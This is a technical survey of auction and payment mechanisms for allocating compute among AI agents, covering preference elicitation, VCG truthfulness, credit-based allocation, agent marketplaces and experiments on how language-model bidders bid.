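With a very small budget of ten value queries per bidder, Maruo and Kashima achieved only 46 per cent of the best welfare in the default version of MRVM. They also tried training the bidders' models jointly, so that answers from one bidder could improve predictions about similar ones. This could suit a developer who runs many copies of one agent on related tasks. With 50 bidders of the same type and 196 licences, joint training raised efficiency by 3 to 4 percentage points for two of the three types and made no real difference for the third. In some mixed groups, it did worse than separate models.

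The designs so far mostly ask about whatever allocation or price looks best at the moment. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) shows that this can take more rounds than necessary. In its example, two bidders want one item, and their values are 2 and 1 with probability 0.25, 4 and 3 with probability 0.35, or 6 and 5 with probability 0.40. A price clears the market if it lies between the two values. A greedy auctioneer tries 5 first, the price most likely to work. If it fails, neither bidder wants the item, which doesn't distinguish the two remaining cases, so the auctioneer tries 3 and then 1, for an average of 1.85 rounds. Starting at about 3.5 works slightly less often, but if it fails, either both bidders want the item or neither does, so the auctioneer knows which price to post next and the average falls to 1.65.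 All five pricing policies trained in the paper learned to start this way.

With more possible cases, the greedy rule can take arbitrarily many times as many rounds. On a standard set of simulated auctions, however, the older greedy method needed fewer queries than the trained policy in three of four domains. But it used roughly 300 to 900 times as much computing time to choose prices, not counting the time spent training the policy. Each bidder wanted only one bundle, which the auctioneer knew in advance.

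### Language models as go-betweens

Huang and colleagues tested whether a language model could speed up the DNF procedure by guessing values that nobody had asked about. They ran auctions of electronics, preserves, and scooters and bicycles, each with six items, for 27 simulated people in groups of three. The classical proxy reached 75 per cent of the best welfare after about ten interactions with each person. GPT-4o mini did no better, even though it had the transcript and could choose the next value or demand query.

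The proxy improved when the model also estimated the value of every remaining bundle. The researchers cut these estimates by a quarter to keep the proxy from overbidding, and it reached 75 per cent after four interactions. It needed only two when it began with an open question, written by the model, about the person's preferences. This is the basis for the paper's claim of approximately efficient outcomes with five times fewer queries. But 75 per cent is a modest target, since wrongly giving both resources to agent 1 in the three-agent example achieves 83 per cent.

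A hybrid proxy used the language model for its first ten rounds and then switched to the classical procedure, reducing the model's remaining estimates by 5 per cent each round. It kept the language model's fast start and eventually reached the best allocation. However, it needed about ten more interactions than the classical proxy to learn a person's exact valuation, so the language model was more useful for approximating a valuation quickly than for learning it exactly.

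GPT-4o mini also simulated the people. It wrote a description of each person's tastes and turned it into a complete, consistent list of values, which determined the person's answers to value and demand queries. The proxies therefore never had to handle the contradictory answers that language models often give. They may also have guessed well partly because the same model had produced the values. This is less of a concern because Gemini 1.5 Flash gave broadly similar values for the same descriptions, but neither model's values are a substitute for those of real people.

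*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to answer questions on students' behalf when assigning courses. Some business schools ask students to value courses on a form, and students make mistakes. Each simulated student filled in the form with a realistic number of mistakes and wrote a description of what they wanted. Llama 3.1 8B read the description and answered 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. A neural network learned from the form and these answers, and the student received the schedule it predicted they would value most.

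This schedule was worth 19.3 per cent more to the student, on average, than the one based on the form alone, and it was better in 74 per cent of cases. An earlier system that asked students to make 20 comparisons themselves gained 14.2 per cent. The language model was right only about 72 per cent of the time, and using a standard training method that was more sensitive to its errors cut the gain from 19.3 to 8.3 per cent. Without a template that made the model go through preferences, complements and substitutes before choosing, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent and the gain was no longer statistically significant.

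The researchers also replaced the language model with simulated answers of known accuracy. Students gained 4 per cent when the answers were 60 per cent accurate. At 55 per cent accuracy, they lost 14 per cent and would have been better off with the form alone, even though in theory the true valuation remains a best fit to the answers at any accuracy above 50 per cent. Every course had unlimited places, so the study measures how well the system learns what one student wants, but not how well it would divide scarce places.

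### When the bidder is an AI agent

Both studies model human bidders and try to save their time and effort. Human auctions can be slow; Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days, as Paul Tosta and colleagues note. An AI agent can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. A developer who owns the agent can also copy it in the middle of a task, ask each copy one question so that no answer influences the next, and then discard the copies. A platform can't do this to a customer's agent unless the owner allows it.

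An agent's proxy might not need to ask the agent anything, because the agent's instructions and logs already describe its task. But they contain little information about how much a processor block would help, and agents predict such benefits poorly. If the proxy and the agent run on the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them, or even among a thousand copies, is weak evidence that the value is right.

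Tokens, however, quickly become a constraint. The 300 comparisons in the course study used nearly 200,000 tokens per student, input and output combined. That is more than four times what each failed agent in the Claude Code incident had used when its session broke off. If the developer is dividing an allowance of a few hundred thousand tokens, such an interview would use up much of it.

Working out an answer can also take far more work than stating it. Agent 1 may not know whether G and T would let it finish until it has tried compiling part of the program, which takes processor time. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm study bidders that start without knowing their own values and must spend computing resources to find them. A bidder's strategy then includes choosing what to compute. Larson and Sandholm note in *Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions*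 that a bidder may even spend resources working out its rivals' values. If agent 1 learned that agents 2 and 3 value G and T at 6 each, and it was sure that the pair was worth less than 12 to itself, it could skip working out whether the value was 9 or 11.

These choices can be bad for the group. In *Miscomputing Ratio*, Larson and Sandholm show that when bidders in a second-price auction choose selfishly what to compute, the outcome can be arbitrarily far from the best one, though carefully designed charges for computing can help. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, they prove that if agents have to work out their own values and can influence the outcome, no mechanism can always give them a dominant strategy that involves neither investigating rivals nor misleading others about their own preferences.

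Rising prices can at least save agents some of the work of finding exact values. An agent that has established that the pair is worth at most 11 to it can drop out once the price passes 11.

### When to stop asking

Hudson and Sandholm's procedure continues until it has proved that one allocation is best. If questions are expensive, the developer should stop earlier, when the next question costs more than it is likely to add in welfare. For a question *q*, the expected gain is

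gain(*q*) = E[best expected welfare after the answer] − best expected welfare now.

The developer asks *q* if gain(*q*) is greater than *λ* · *t*(*q*). *t*(*q*) is the number of tokens needed to ask the question, work out the answer and state it, and *λ* is what a token would be worth elsewhere, such as the shadow price from CLEAR. Any other compute the agent uses to find the answer should also count against the gain.

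Suppose G and T are worth 6 each to agents 2 and 3, and the developer thinks the pair is equally likely to be worth any value from 10 to 13 to agent 1. Without asking, the developer would split G and T between agents 2 and 3, for a welfare of 12. An exact answer would change this only if it were above 12, which has a probability of one third. The average gain would then be 0.5, so the question is worth about 0.17. A question that asks only whether the pair is worth more than 12 is worth just as much and may be easier to answer. If 1,000 tokens are worth 0.1, a 500-token question uses tokens worth 0.05, and the developer should ask it. If agent 1 needs a 5,000-token trial run to answer, those tokens are worth 0.5, and the developer should split the resources without asking.

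A developer who doesn't want to guess probabilities can use the bounds alone. Splitting the resources loses at most 1, so all further questions together can't add more than that, and the developer should stop once they would cost more than 1. This rule makes stopping less likely, and would still allow the trial run at a cost of 0.5.

Judging one question at a time can also make the developer stop too soon. Suppose it knows that the pair is worth 10 to agent 1, and that G to agent 2 and T to agent 3 are each worth either 2 or 6 with equal probability. Splitting the resources has an expected value of 8, so it plans to give agent 1 the pair. If it asks only agent 2 and hears 6, the expected value of splitting rises to 10, which only matches the current plan. The same holds for asking only agent 3, so each question seems worthless on its own. But if it asks both, there is a one-in-four chance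 that both answers are 6, which would make splitting worth 12, or 2 more than the current plan. Asking both questions is therefore worth 0.5 on average. Before stopping, the developer should check small sets of questions as well as single ones.

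## Payment rules that make truthful reports the best choice

Asking fewer questions doesn't make the answers honest. When agents paid nothing for their claims, agent 1 gained by claiming 13 for a pair worth 10 to it. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule lets agents claim any value, but charges each agent for the effect of its claim on the others. Under certain conditions, an agent then can't do better than report truthfully.

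### The VCG payment

Each agent *i* reports a valuation *w*ᵢ, which may differ from its true valuation *v*ᵢ. The developer chooses the allocation *a*\* with the highest total reported value. Let *O*ᵢ(*a*) be the total that the other agents report for an allocation *a*, and let *M*ᵢ be the highest total they could have if agent *i* were absent. Agent *i* pays

*p*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ(*a*\*).

In the three-agent example, honest reports lead the developer to give G to agent 2 and T to agent 3. Without agent 2, the best allocation would give the pair to agent 1, for a value of 10. With agent 2 present, the other agents get a total value of 6, all of it from agent 3's use of T. Agent 2 therefore pays 10 − 6 = 4 and keeps a surplus of 2, and the same holds for agent 3. Agent 1 gets nothing and pays nothing. If agent 1 claims 13 instead, it wins the pair but pays 12, the value agents 2 and 3 would have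 had without it. It loses 2, since the pair is worth only 10 to it.

An agent's claim affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. The table shows agent 1's gain for three claims, depending on the total agents 2 and 3 claim for the split. The true value of the pair is 10.

| Claims of agents 2 and 3 | Agent 1 claims 7 | Agent 1 claims 10 | Agent 1 claims 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
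| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The truthful claim is never worse than the others. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give a short proof that this holds in general. Agent *i*'s utility is its true value minus its payment:

*v*ᵢ(*a*\*) − *p*ᵢ = [*v*ᵢ(*a*\*) + *O*ᵢ(*a*\*)] − *M*ᵢ.

The agent can't influence *M*ᵢ, so it wants the allocation that maximises the expression in brackets. The developer picks the allocation that maximises *w*ᵢ(*a*) + *O*ᵢ(*a*). If the agent reports *w*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ, the two expressions are the same, so the developer picks the best allocation for the agent. A false report either leaves that choice unchanged or changes it to one that is no better for the agent. This holds whether or not the other agents are honest. An honest agent also can't lose by taking part, because the developer could have given it nothing,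 and the expression in brackets would then equal *M*ᵢ.

Market-clearing prices don't make truthful reports the best choice. At 5.5 each for G and T, agent 2 gains only 0.5 by reporting truthfully. If it reports that G is worth just 4 to it, the only market-clearing prices are 4 for G and 6 for T, and its gain rises to 2. VCG charges agent 2 the same 4 when it reports truthfully.

### What the proof assumes about the agent

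The proof treats a payment as a loss to the agent. That is already true for people who bid their own money, but someone has to make it true for an AI agent, for example by training it with a reward equal to the value of the outcome minus the payment. The other agents' claims also have to vary during training. If agents 2 and 3 always claimed 12 between them, agent 1 would earn zero with any claim below 12, so training would not favor 10 over 2 or 11.9. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks has even less reason to be careful, because its training never penalized payments, even though its instructions may state that the pair costs 12.

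Credits that buy compute later make the payment matter to the agents, but a credit may be worth more to some agents than to others. Suppose agents 2 and 3 can each gain 1 in value from a later credit, while agent 1 is nearly finished and can gain only 0.5. The pair of resources is worth 10 to agent 1, so it reports 20 credits. It wins against the 12 credits that the others report and pays 12 credits, which are worth only 6 to it. All three agents have told the truth, yet the two resources produce 10 in value instead of 12.

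On a platform, the agent's owner usually pays the charge. The owner then has the incentive that the proof requires, but the agent has it only if the owner passes it on through training, instructions or a spending limit. Otherwise agent 1 may claim a value of 13, leaving its owner to pay 12 for something worth 10. Repeated bills like this at least give the owner a reason to fix the agent. A developer who owns all the agents gets no such warning, because the money only moves between its own accounts.

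The agent must also know what the bundle is worth to it. If agent 1 mistakenly believes that the pair is worth 13, it wins, loses 2, and reduces welfare just as if it had lied. Agents predict their token use and success rates poorly, so much of the error in their reports may remain even when the payment rule removes the motive to lie.

Reporting an expected value is enough if the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose G is worth either 12 or nothing to agent 2, with equal probability. Agent 2 should report 6. But if it is risk-averse, it might pay no more than 3 for that gamble, and would report 3. Agent 1 would then win with 10 against 9, and expected welfare would fall from 12 to 10. Barkan and colleagues saw signs of such risk aversion in one model after it had failed at some tasks.

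VCG also assumes that an agent cares only about what it receives and pays. Suppose agent 1's owner competes with the owners of agents 2 and 3. If agent 1 knows the other two agents' claims and expects to lose, it can claim 11.9 at no cost to itself, which raises each of the other agents' payments from 4 to 5.9. A platform that enters its own agent in the auction also has an incentive to inflate that agent's claim, because the platform collects the payments.

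Agents on a joint project have a stake in each other's success, since agent 2 may need agent 3 to finish its tests. VCG can take this into account if agents report values for whole allocations, which is how Nisan and Ronen define a valuation. But this makes reports much longer, because there are far more allocations than bundles.

### Why the developer must find the exact optimum

To apply VCG, the developer has to find the best allocation for all the agents, and then the best allocation without each agent in turn. This turns exact optimisation into a truthful mechanism with *n* + 1 runs of the optimiser for *n* agents (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020, *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*). With many resources, even one exact run may take too long. An obvious shortcut is to use a faster, approximate method and calculate VCG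 payments from its results.

This can make lying profitable. Suppose a greedy method serves the agent with the highest claim per resource first, and T is worth only 3 to agent 3, with the other values unchanged. Agent 1 truthfully claims 5 per resource, so the method gives G to agent 2, which claims 6, and then T to agent 3. Welfare is 9, although giving the pair to agent 1 would yield 10. If agent 1 instead claims 13 for the pair, or 6.5 per resource, it wins the pair. It pays 9, the total value the others would have received under the method without it, and gains 1.

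The lie also raises welfare from 9 to 10. Nisan and Ronen point out that, under VCG payments, an agent's only reason to misreport is to help the method find a better allocation. But the agent has to guess what the others will claim. If T is in fact worth 6 to agent 3, the same claim of 13 makes agent 1 pay 12 and lowers welfare from 12 to 10, so no single report is best in both cases.

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham showed in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* that VCG-style payments fail to make a greedy auction truthful, and found conditions under which a restricted class of bidders does best by telling the truth. In the example, where each agent needs one particular bundle, the developer could charge each winner the lowest claim with which the greedy method would still have served it. To win, Agent 1 would have to claim more than 12 and would pay 12,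 so it would have no reason to lie. The developer would have to accept a welfare of 9 instead of 10.

With VCG payments, nearly every approximate method has this problem. Nisan and Ronen prove that an approximate method can be truthful in a combinatorial auction only if it sometimes withholds a resource from the only agent that wants it. The developer can instead restrict the possible allocations in advance and optimise exactly among those that remain. For example, the developer could sell G and T only as a pair. With all values as in the original example, agent 1 would win with a claim of 10 and pay 6. Every agent could safely be honest, but welfare would be 10 instead of 12.

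They also propose a "second chance" mechanism that lets agents improve the method's allocation without lying. Agent 1 reports 10 and appeals, asking the developer to rerun the method as if it had reported 13. The developer judges both allocations by the original reports. The appeal succeeds if T is worth 3 to agent 3, because welfare rises from 9 to 10, but fails if T is worth 6, because welfare would fall from 12 to 10. An agent that thinks a lie might help can therefore report honestly and submit the lie as an appeal. This guarantee is weaker than VCG's because it covers only the lies that the agent thinks of.

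### Truthfulness can take more communication

VCG payments also require information that the allocation does not. The rising-price auction split G and T correctly after showing only that the pair was worth between 8 and 11 to agent 1. But the payments from agents 2 and 3 each equal agent 1's exact value for the pair minus 6, so agent 2's payment could have been anything from 2 to 5.

The guarantee of truthfulness is a little weaker when questions come in several rounds, because an agent could change its later answers based on what it has learned about the others. The usual definition therefore requires only that honesty is an agent's best choice as long as the other agents answer according to some valuation, even if it isn't their true one.

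For some kinds of valuation, ensuring truthful reports takes little more communication than finding an efficient allocation. Under gross substitutes, the exact optimum can be found with a manageable amount of communication, so the developer can use VCG. For unrestricted valuations, welfare guarantees are weak even for methods that don't ensure truthfulness, and truthful methods match those guarantees up to a constant factor.

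Assadi and colleagues proved the first gap between these extremes, for two agents with XOS valuations. An XOS valuation consists of several lists that each assign every resource its own value, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any one list. The lists might represent different plans for the same task. If one list assigns 4 to G and 2 to memory, and another assigns 5 to T and 1 to memory, then G and memory are worth 6 together, but G and T are worth only 5.

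For two such agents and *m* resources, an older, non-truthful method guarantees three quarters of the best welfare, with communication that grows polynomially with *m*. Assadi and colleagues prove that any deterministic truthful mechanism that guarantees a fixed share above 3/4 − 1/240 (about 74.6 per cent) needs communication that grows exponentially with *m*.

Their proof uses Dobzinski's theorem that if a truthful mechanism for two XOS agents needs little communication, then so does some protocol with the same welfare guarantee in which each agent sends just one message, without seeing the other's. It is therefore enough to show that no such one-message protocol can achieve the guarantee with little communication. The proof builds on an earlier construction in which each agent has exponentially many plans, and one of them may fit perfectly with one of the other agent's. If the agents could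 exchange several messages, they could first describe the pattern behind their plans and then each recognise its matching plan, but with one message each, neither knows which plan to mention.

The proven gap is less than half a percentage point, so it shows that truthfulness can require extra communication but not that the effect is large in practice. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) finds a wider gap for three agents whose valuations are either subadditive or concern a single desired bundle. A deterministic truthful mechanism needs exponential communication to guarantee 36.6 per cent of the best welfare, while a method without truthfulness can guarantee 50 per cent with a manageable amount. The gap between known methods was wider still when Assadi and colleagues wrote. For submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations, the best known deterministic truthful mechanism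 guaranteed only a share on the order of 1/√*m*, while other methods guaranteed a constant share. Nobody had shown how much of that difference was unavoidable.

### Credits in place of money

If a developer chooses not to use money, an agent loses nothing by overstating what a resource is worth to it in a single round. If the agents compete repeatedly, a fixed allowance of credits can discourage exaggeration, because a credit spent now isn't available later.

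Lin, Fikioris and colleagues analyse a simple version in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*. In each of many rounds, the developer can give one item to one agent. Each agent privately learns what that round's item is worth to it. An agent's values come from a fixed distribution and are independent across rounds and agents. The developer also sets a fair share for each agent, such as one third for each of three agents. The benchmark is an agent's ideal utility, which for a one-third share is what it would get if it had the item in its favourite third of the rounds.

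Three agents with equal shares over 300 rounds would start with 100 credits each. In each round, any agent with credits left can ask for the item, and the developer picks a winner at random from those that ask. If *k* agents ask, the winner pays (8/3) · *k*/(*k* + 1) credits, which is 1.33 credits if nobody else asks and 2 if all three ask. An agent that has run out of credits can't ask again.

Lin and colleagues recommend that an agent ask only when the item's value is in the top third of its distribution. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no other agent ever asks. Then 100 credits pay for 75 wins, whether the agent follows this rule or asks in every round. If it asks in every round, the items it wins are worth 0.5 on average, for a total of 37.5. If it follows the rule, they are worth 0.83 on average, for a total of 62.5, or 75 per cent of the ideal.

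Whatever the others do, an agent that follows this strategy gets on average at least 62.5 per cent of its ideal utility, minus a loss that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The other agents can block it only by asking often, which uses up their credits. If the agent never runs out of credits, the limit on the others' credits ensures that it wins often enough. If it does run out, it must have won many rounds to spend so much. The factor of 8/3 makes the guarantee the same in both cases.

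The guarantee is close to the best possible. Suppose many agents have equal shares and each wants the item only in a random fraction of rounds equal to its share. In some rounds several agents will want the item and in others none will, so even if they all report honestly, they can get only about 63 per cent of their ideal utility on average. Earlier mechanisms, which used first-price auctions with credits, guaranteed 50 per cent and later 59 per cent.

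However, if every agent follows the recommended strategy, they don't spend all their credits, and an agent can gain by asking more often. Lin and colleagues show that with equal shares, raising the payments by about 2 per cent removes this incentive. An agent that follows the strategy then gets at least 63 per cent of its ideal utility if the others follow it too, and at least 61 per cent whatever they do.

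These guarantees are relative to each agent's own values. The mechanism doesn't determine whether agent 1's task is worth more than agent 2's, because without money their values have no common unit. The developer has to judge how important the tasks are and set the shares accordingly. The model also has one item per round and adds up an agent's values across rounds, so it doesn't cover an agent that needs G and T together. The proof assumes that an agent's values are independent across rounds, so it doesn't apply if important work comes in bursts.

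### Auctions designed for AI agents

*IEMAS* applies VCG payments to clients whose tasks compete for agents with limited capacity. A client's value for a match depends on the predicted quality and delay of the answer, while the platform calculates the agents' costs from token counts. The paper assumes these costs are honest and analyses only misreporting by clients. Since each task goes to one agent, complements don't arise, and a standard network-flow algorithm finds the exact optimum, so VCG remains truthful. A truthful and efficient mechanism generally can't guarantee both that nobody loses by taking part and that the platform never runs a deficit. Here, the platform can ensure that clients' payments cover the agents' costs because it already knows those costs.

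To test the incentives, the researchers simulated honest, high, low and random bidding for 100 rounds, and honest bidding earned the most. Testing three alternatives can't show that honesty is always best, so that claim depends on the proof. It is also unclear how much clients can misreport, because the matching uses values the platform derives from its own predictions.

The other results concern routing. On multi-turn conversations, IEMAS had a cache hit rate of 80 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the best alternative, because it sent follow-up questions to agents that had already processed the earlier turns. The paper says this made IEMAS about 35 per cent cheaper than the next cheapest method, but in its own results IEMAS was only 27 per cent cheaper than another method, RouterDC.

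A truthful payment rule can also change how much compute a provider uses. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. One provider can reach 70 per cent accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or 90 per cent at $1. The cheaper option creates $1.15 of value after costs, and the more expensive one creates $0.80. But if the provider charges 25 per cent above its costs, it earns about 6 cents from the cheaper option and 25 cents from the more expensive one. It chooses the more expensive option, because its only rival is worse for the user in either case.

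Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction, in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The best offer wins, and the payment leaves the user about as well off as the runner-up's offer would have. In the example, the rival can create at most $0.50 of value after costs. The first provider would earn $0.65 from the cheaper option and $0.30 from the expensive one, so it would choose the cheaper one. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-based models, they found that the existing way of charging for compute was up to 19 per cent inefficient. Their auction still needs a way to check that the winner delivers the quality it promised.

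*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* shows a case where second-price payments become expensive. Agents bid for a partly finished task, work on it, and sell the result to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward. The task is worth its expected resale price minus the cost of the work to an agent in the middle of the chain. A small neural network, not the language model, learns this value for each agent from past sales. A central language model helps by scoring how relevant each agent is to the task.

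Under a second-price rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid. If the seller receives that amount, it earns too little when the winner has no close competitor. If the seller receives the highest bid, the platform must pay the difference. In a simulated chain of translators with one agent for each step, the platform had to add $0.88 at one point, although a finished translation brought in only $1. Without the subsidy, earlier agents couldn't cover their costs and dropped out, and the market collapsed. A first-price auction, in which the buyer pays its own bid, failed in the same way because an agent without competitors bid almost nothing.

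When several agents with slightly different costs competed at each step, the market found the cheapest route. The researchers then used first-price auctions for the remaining experiments. They had set each agent's bid to its estimated value under both second-price rules, so the comparison doesn't test whether agents would learn to bid truthfully.

Their results also show that an agent may fail to learn its best bid. In the simulated news market, 73.4 per cent of tasks succeeded when each agent raised its bids after a loss and lowered them after a win, but only 40 per cent succeeded when the agents used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition increased, even winning bids earned less than that average, so PPO lowered the next bids when the agent needed to raise them.

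In a mathematics test, the auction also determined when the agents stopped working. One agent bid to submit the current answer, and others bid to check or improve it. With the auction, the agents solved 74.8 per cent of the problems, with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. When a prompted model made these decisions instead, they solved 72.6 per cent, with an average of 0.24 revisions.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms may not need truthful bids. In its market, agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value is its expected reward minus its costs. It can profit only by bidding less than this, which economists call shading. Shading can let an agent with a lower value win. For example, an agent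 that values the prompt at 10 and bids 7 loses to one that values it at 8 and bids 7.5. But if both shade by the same percentage, the agent with the higher value still wins.

When each agent bids as well as it can given how the others bid, a first-price auction for a single item achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63 per cent, of the best welfare. If the agents' values are independent, the minimum is 86 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues show that close competition also raises the minimum. If at least two agents always value the prompt at no less than a fraction *α* of the expected highest value, the minimum is

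(1 − 1/*e*) + *α*/*e*.

When *α* is one half, this is 82 per cent. A platform can create similar competition by entering its own model and openly bidding that model's value.

They tested this with recorded results from 110 models on more than 30,000 prompts. They estimated each model's chance of success from its results on similar prompts, subtracted a cost based on its size, and gave each simulated bidder its own value. They then computed bidding strategies that left no bidder with much to gain by switching. The auction achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible welfare, and 98.8 per cent when they searched for strategies that reduced it. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average result for that type achieved 89.4 per cent. These bidders knew their values and used well-chosen strategies, so the results may not carry over to language models that have to estimate their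 values and choose their own bids.

In a market with one strong general model and three weaker specialised ones, the welfare loss rose to 5.1 per cent when strategies were chosen to reduce welfare. The loss fell to 0.8 per cent when a second general model replaced one of the specialised ones. Winners in the second market still bid about 22 per cent less than their values, so a platform that treated bids as valuations would underestimate what the prompts were worth to the winners, even though it had allocated the prompts almost perfectly.

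## How language-model agents bid and report in practice

With VCG payments, an agent does best by reporting truthfully, but a language model may not do so. Researchers test this by telling each agent what an item is worth to it, letting several agents bid, and measuring how far each agent's bid is from its best bid.

### Giving the agent a known value

A coding agent that reports a value of 9 for a block of compute worth 1 may be exaggerating, or it may have misjudged how much the block would help. Experimenters can rule out misjudgement by stating the value in the prompt. If they tell an agent that an item is worth $34 to it and it bids $31, the $3 gap must come from how it turned the value into a bid.

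The gap between an agent's bid and its value is easiest to interpret in a second-price auction. For a single item this is the VCG rule, so an agent does best by bidding its value, whatever the others do. In a first-price auction, an agent should bid less than its value, and how much less depends on its rivals. If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and all *n* agents bid as well as they can against each other, each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value. With three agents, that is two thirds, but an agent that bids 80 per cent isn't necessarily making a mistake, because its rivals may bid differently. If they always bid $24, for example, an agent with a value of $30 does best by bidding just above $24.

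When an agent does not bid its value in a second-price auction, it may have miscalculated, it may be imitating how people bid or write about bidding, or it may expect to gain from a false report. Researchers can try to distinguish these explanations by changing the experiment.

| Change | If the cause is calculation error | If it is imitation | If it is strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the choice easier, at the same payment rule | Errors shrink | Bids may not change | Bids stay the same |
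| Change the payment rule | Errors grow where the best bid is harder to find | Bids stay about the same | Bids follow the rule |
| Reword the same rule | Errors shrink if the wording is clearer | Bids follow the wording | Bids stay the same |
| Remove the gain from a false report | Errors remain | Bids stay about the same | False reports stop |

These predictions can overlap. For example, clearer wording might help an agent calculate, but it might also remind the agent of a different kind of auction.

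### Sealed bids

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three-agent auctions and told each agent to maximise its expected profit. They tested five models in seven auction formats. In two of these, the price rises on a clock until only one agent remains, and that agent pays the price at which its last rival left. The table gives the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretically best one, as a percentage of the average best bid. "Related values" means that a high value for one agent makes high values for the others more likely.

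| Format | People | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 38.2 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 54.9 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 53.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Clock, exits visible, related values | 3.5 | too few bids | 0.8 | too few bids | 5.7 | no bids |
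| Clock, exits hidden, related values | 5.8 | too few bids | 0.5 | 1.3 | too few bids | no bids |

The figures for people are approximate, because the researchers reconstructed them from summary statistics in older laboratory studies.

GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly in all three sealed formats, while the small Llama model was far off in all of them. This suggests that many of the errors come from limited ability. Deliberate misreporting is a poor explanation for the second-price results, since a false bid in a single second-price auction can't earn the agent more than a truthful one.

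The models also don't simply copy the people in these experiments. In one of the older second-price studies, 67 per cent of people's bids were above value and only 6 per cent below. Most of the models tended to bid too low instead. Of GPT-4o's bids that were more than 2 per cent from its value, 81 per cent were too low, as were all of Gemini's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bid too high. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. But the best first-price bid is harder to work out, so this pattern could arise without imitation.

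There is better evidence that models follow a habit from elsewhere. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave GPT-4o the same kind of values in first-price, second-price and third-price auctions, where the winner pays the highest, second-highest and third-highest bid respectively, and asked for a short plan before each bid. In theory, each of three bidders should bid two thirds of its value in the first-price auction, its full value in the second-price auction and twice its value in the third-price auction. GPT-4o bid 82, 88 and 88 per cent of its value. It wrote that it would bid below its value in 66, 68 and 60 per cent of its plans, typically to keep a profit margin. Bidding below value makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but not in a second-price auction. The habit may come from ordinary advice about buying things, although the experiment doesn't show where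 the model learned it.

Knowing the exact value also makes bidding much easier than it would be for an agent that needs compute. In two formats, Shah and colleagues gave each agent only a noisy estimate of an item that was worth the same to everyone. The winner then tends to be the agent with the most inflated estimate, so agents should allow for this when they bid. GPT-5-mini's deviations were 30.2 per cent under first-price rules and 14.8 per cent under second-price rules. These percentages are based on profit, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that even a model that handles known values almost perfectly can go wrong when it has to estimate them.

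### Obviously truthful formats

To see that truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction, an agent must compare its possible bids against each possible set of rival bids. A format is obviously truthful, or "obviously strategy-proof" in the economics literature, if the agent can skip this comparison because, at any point where it could first depart from truthful play, the worst outcome of remaining truthful is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

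Suppose agent 2 values the processor block G at 6, and G is the only item for sale in a sealed second-price auction. The worst outcome of bidding 6 is that the agent loses and gains nothing. The best outcome of bidding 5 is that it gets G almost free and gains nearly 6. The auction is therefore not obviously truthful, even though a bid of 5 never does better than a bid of 6 against the same rival bids.

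The agent's choice is simpler in a rising-clock auction. Suppose the resource is worth 6 to the agent. At a price of 4, leaving gives it a gain of zero, and staying with a plan to leave at 6 can't do worse. Once the price is above 6, leaving still gives it zero, while winning would mean a loss. The agent doesn't have to think about the other bidders in either case.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two formats under the same payment rule. Three bidders had values between $0 and $49, and bidders in the clock auction could not see when others dropped out. The table shows the average bid or exit price minus the value.

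| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock helped all four models, though Gemini only slightly, and largely eliminated the individual errors of $10 to $20 seen with sealed bids. Shah and colleagues also found smaller errors with clocks wherever they had enough bids to compare. Since the incentives were the same, this improvement would be expected if the agents had trouble calculating. But a clock also leaves less room for the habit of bidding below value. For example, Gemini, with a value of $34, planned to leave at $33.50, only one clock step too early.

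Merely describing a clock was less reliable. Shah and colleagues kept the sealed bid but told agents to treat it as the price at which they would automatically drop out of an imaginary clock auction. The share of GPT-4o's bids within 2 per cent of its value rose from 28 to 45 per cent, but the share fell from 28 to 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 62 to 37 per cent for Gemini.

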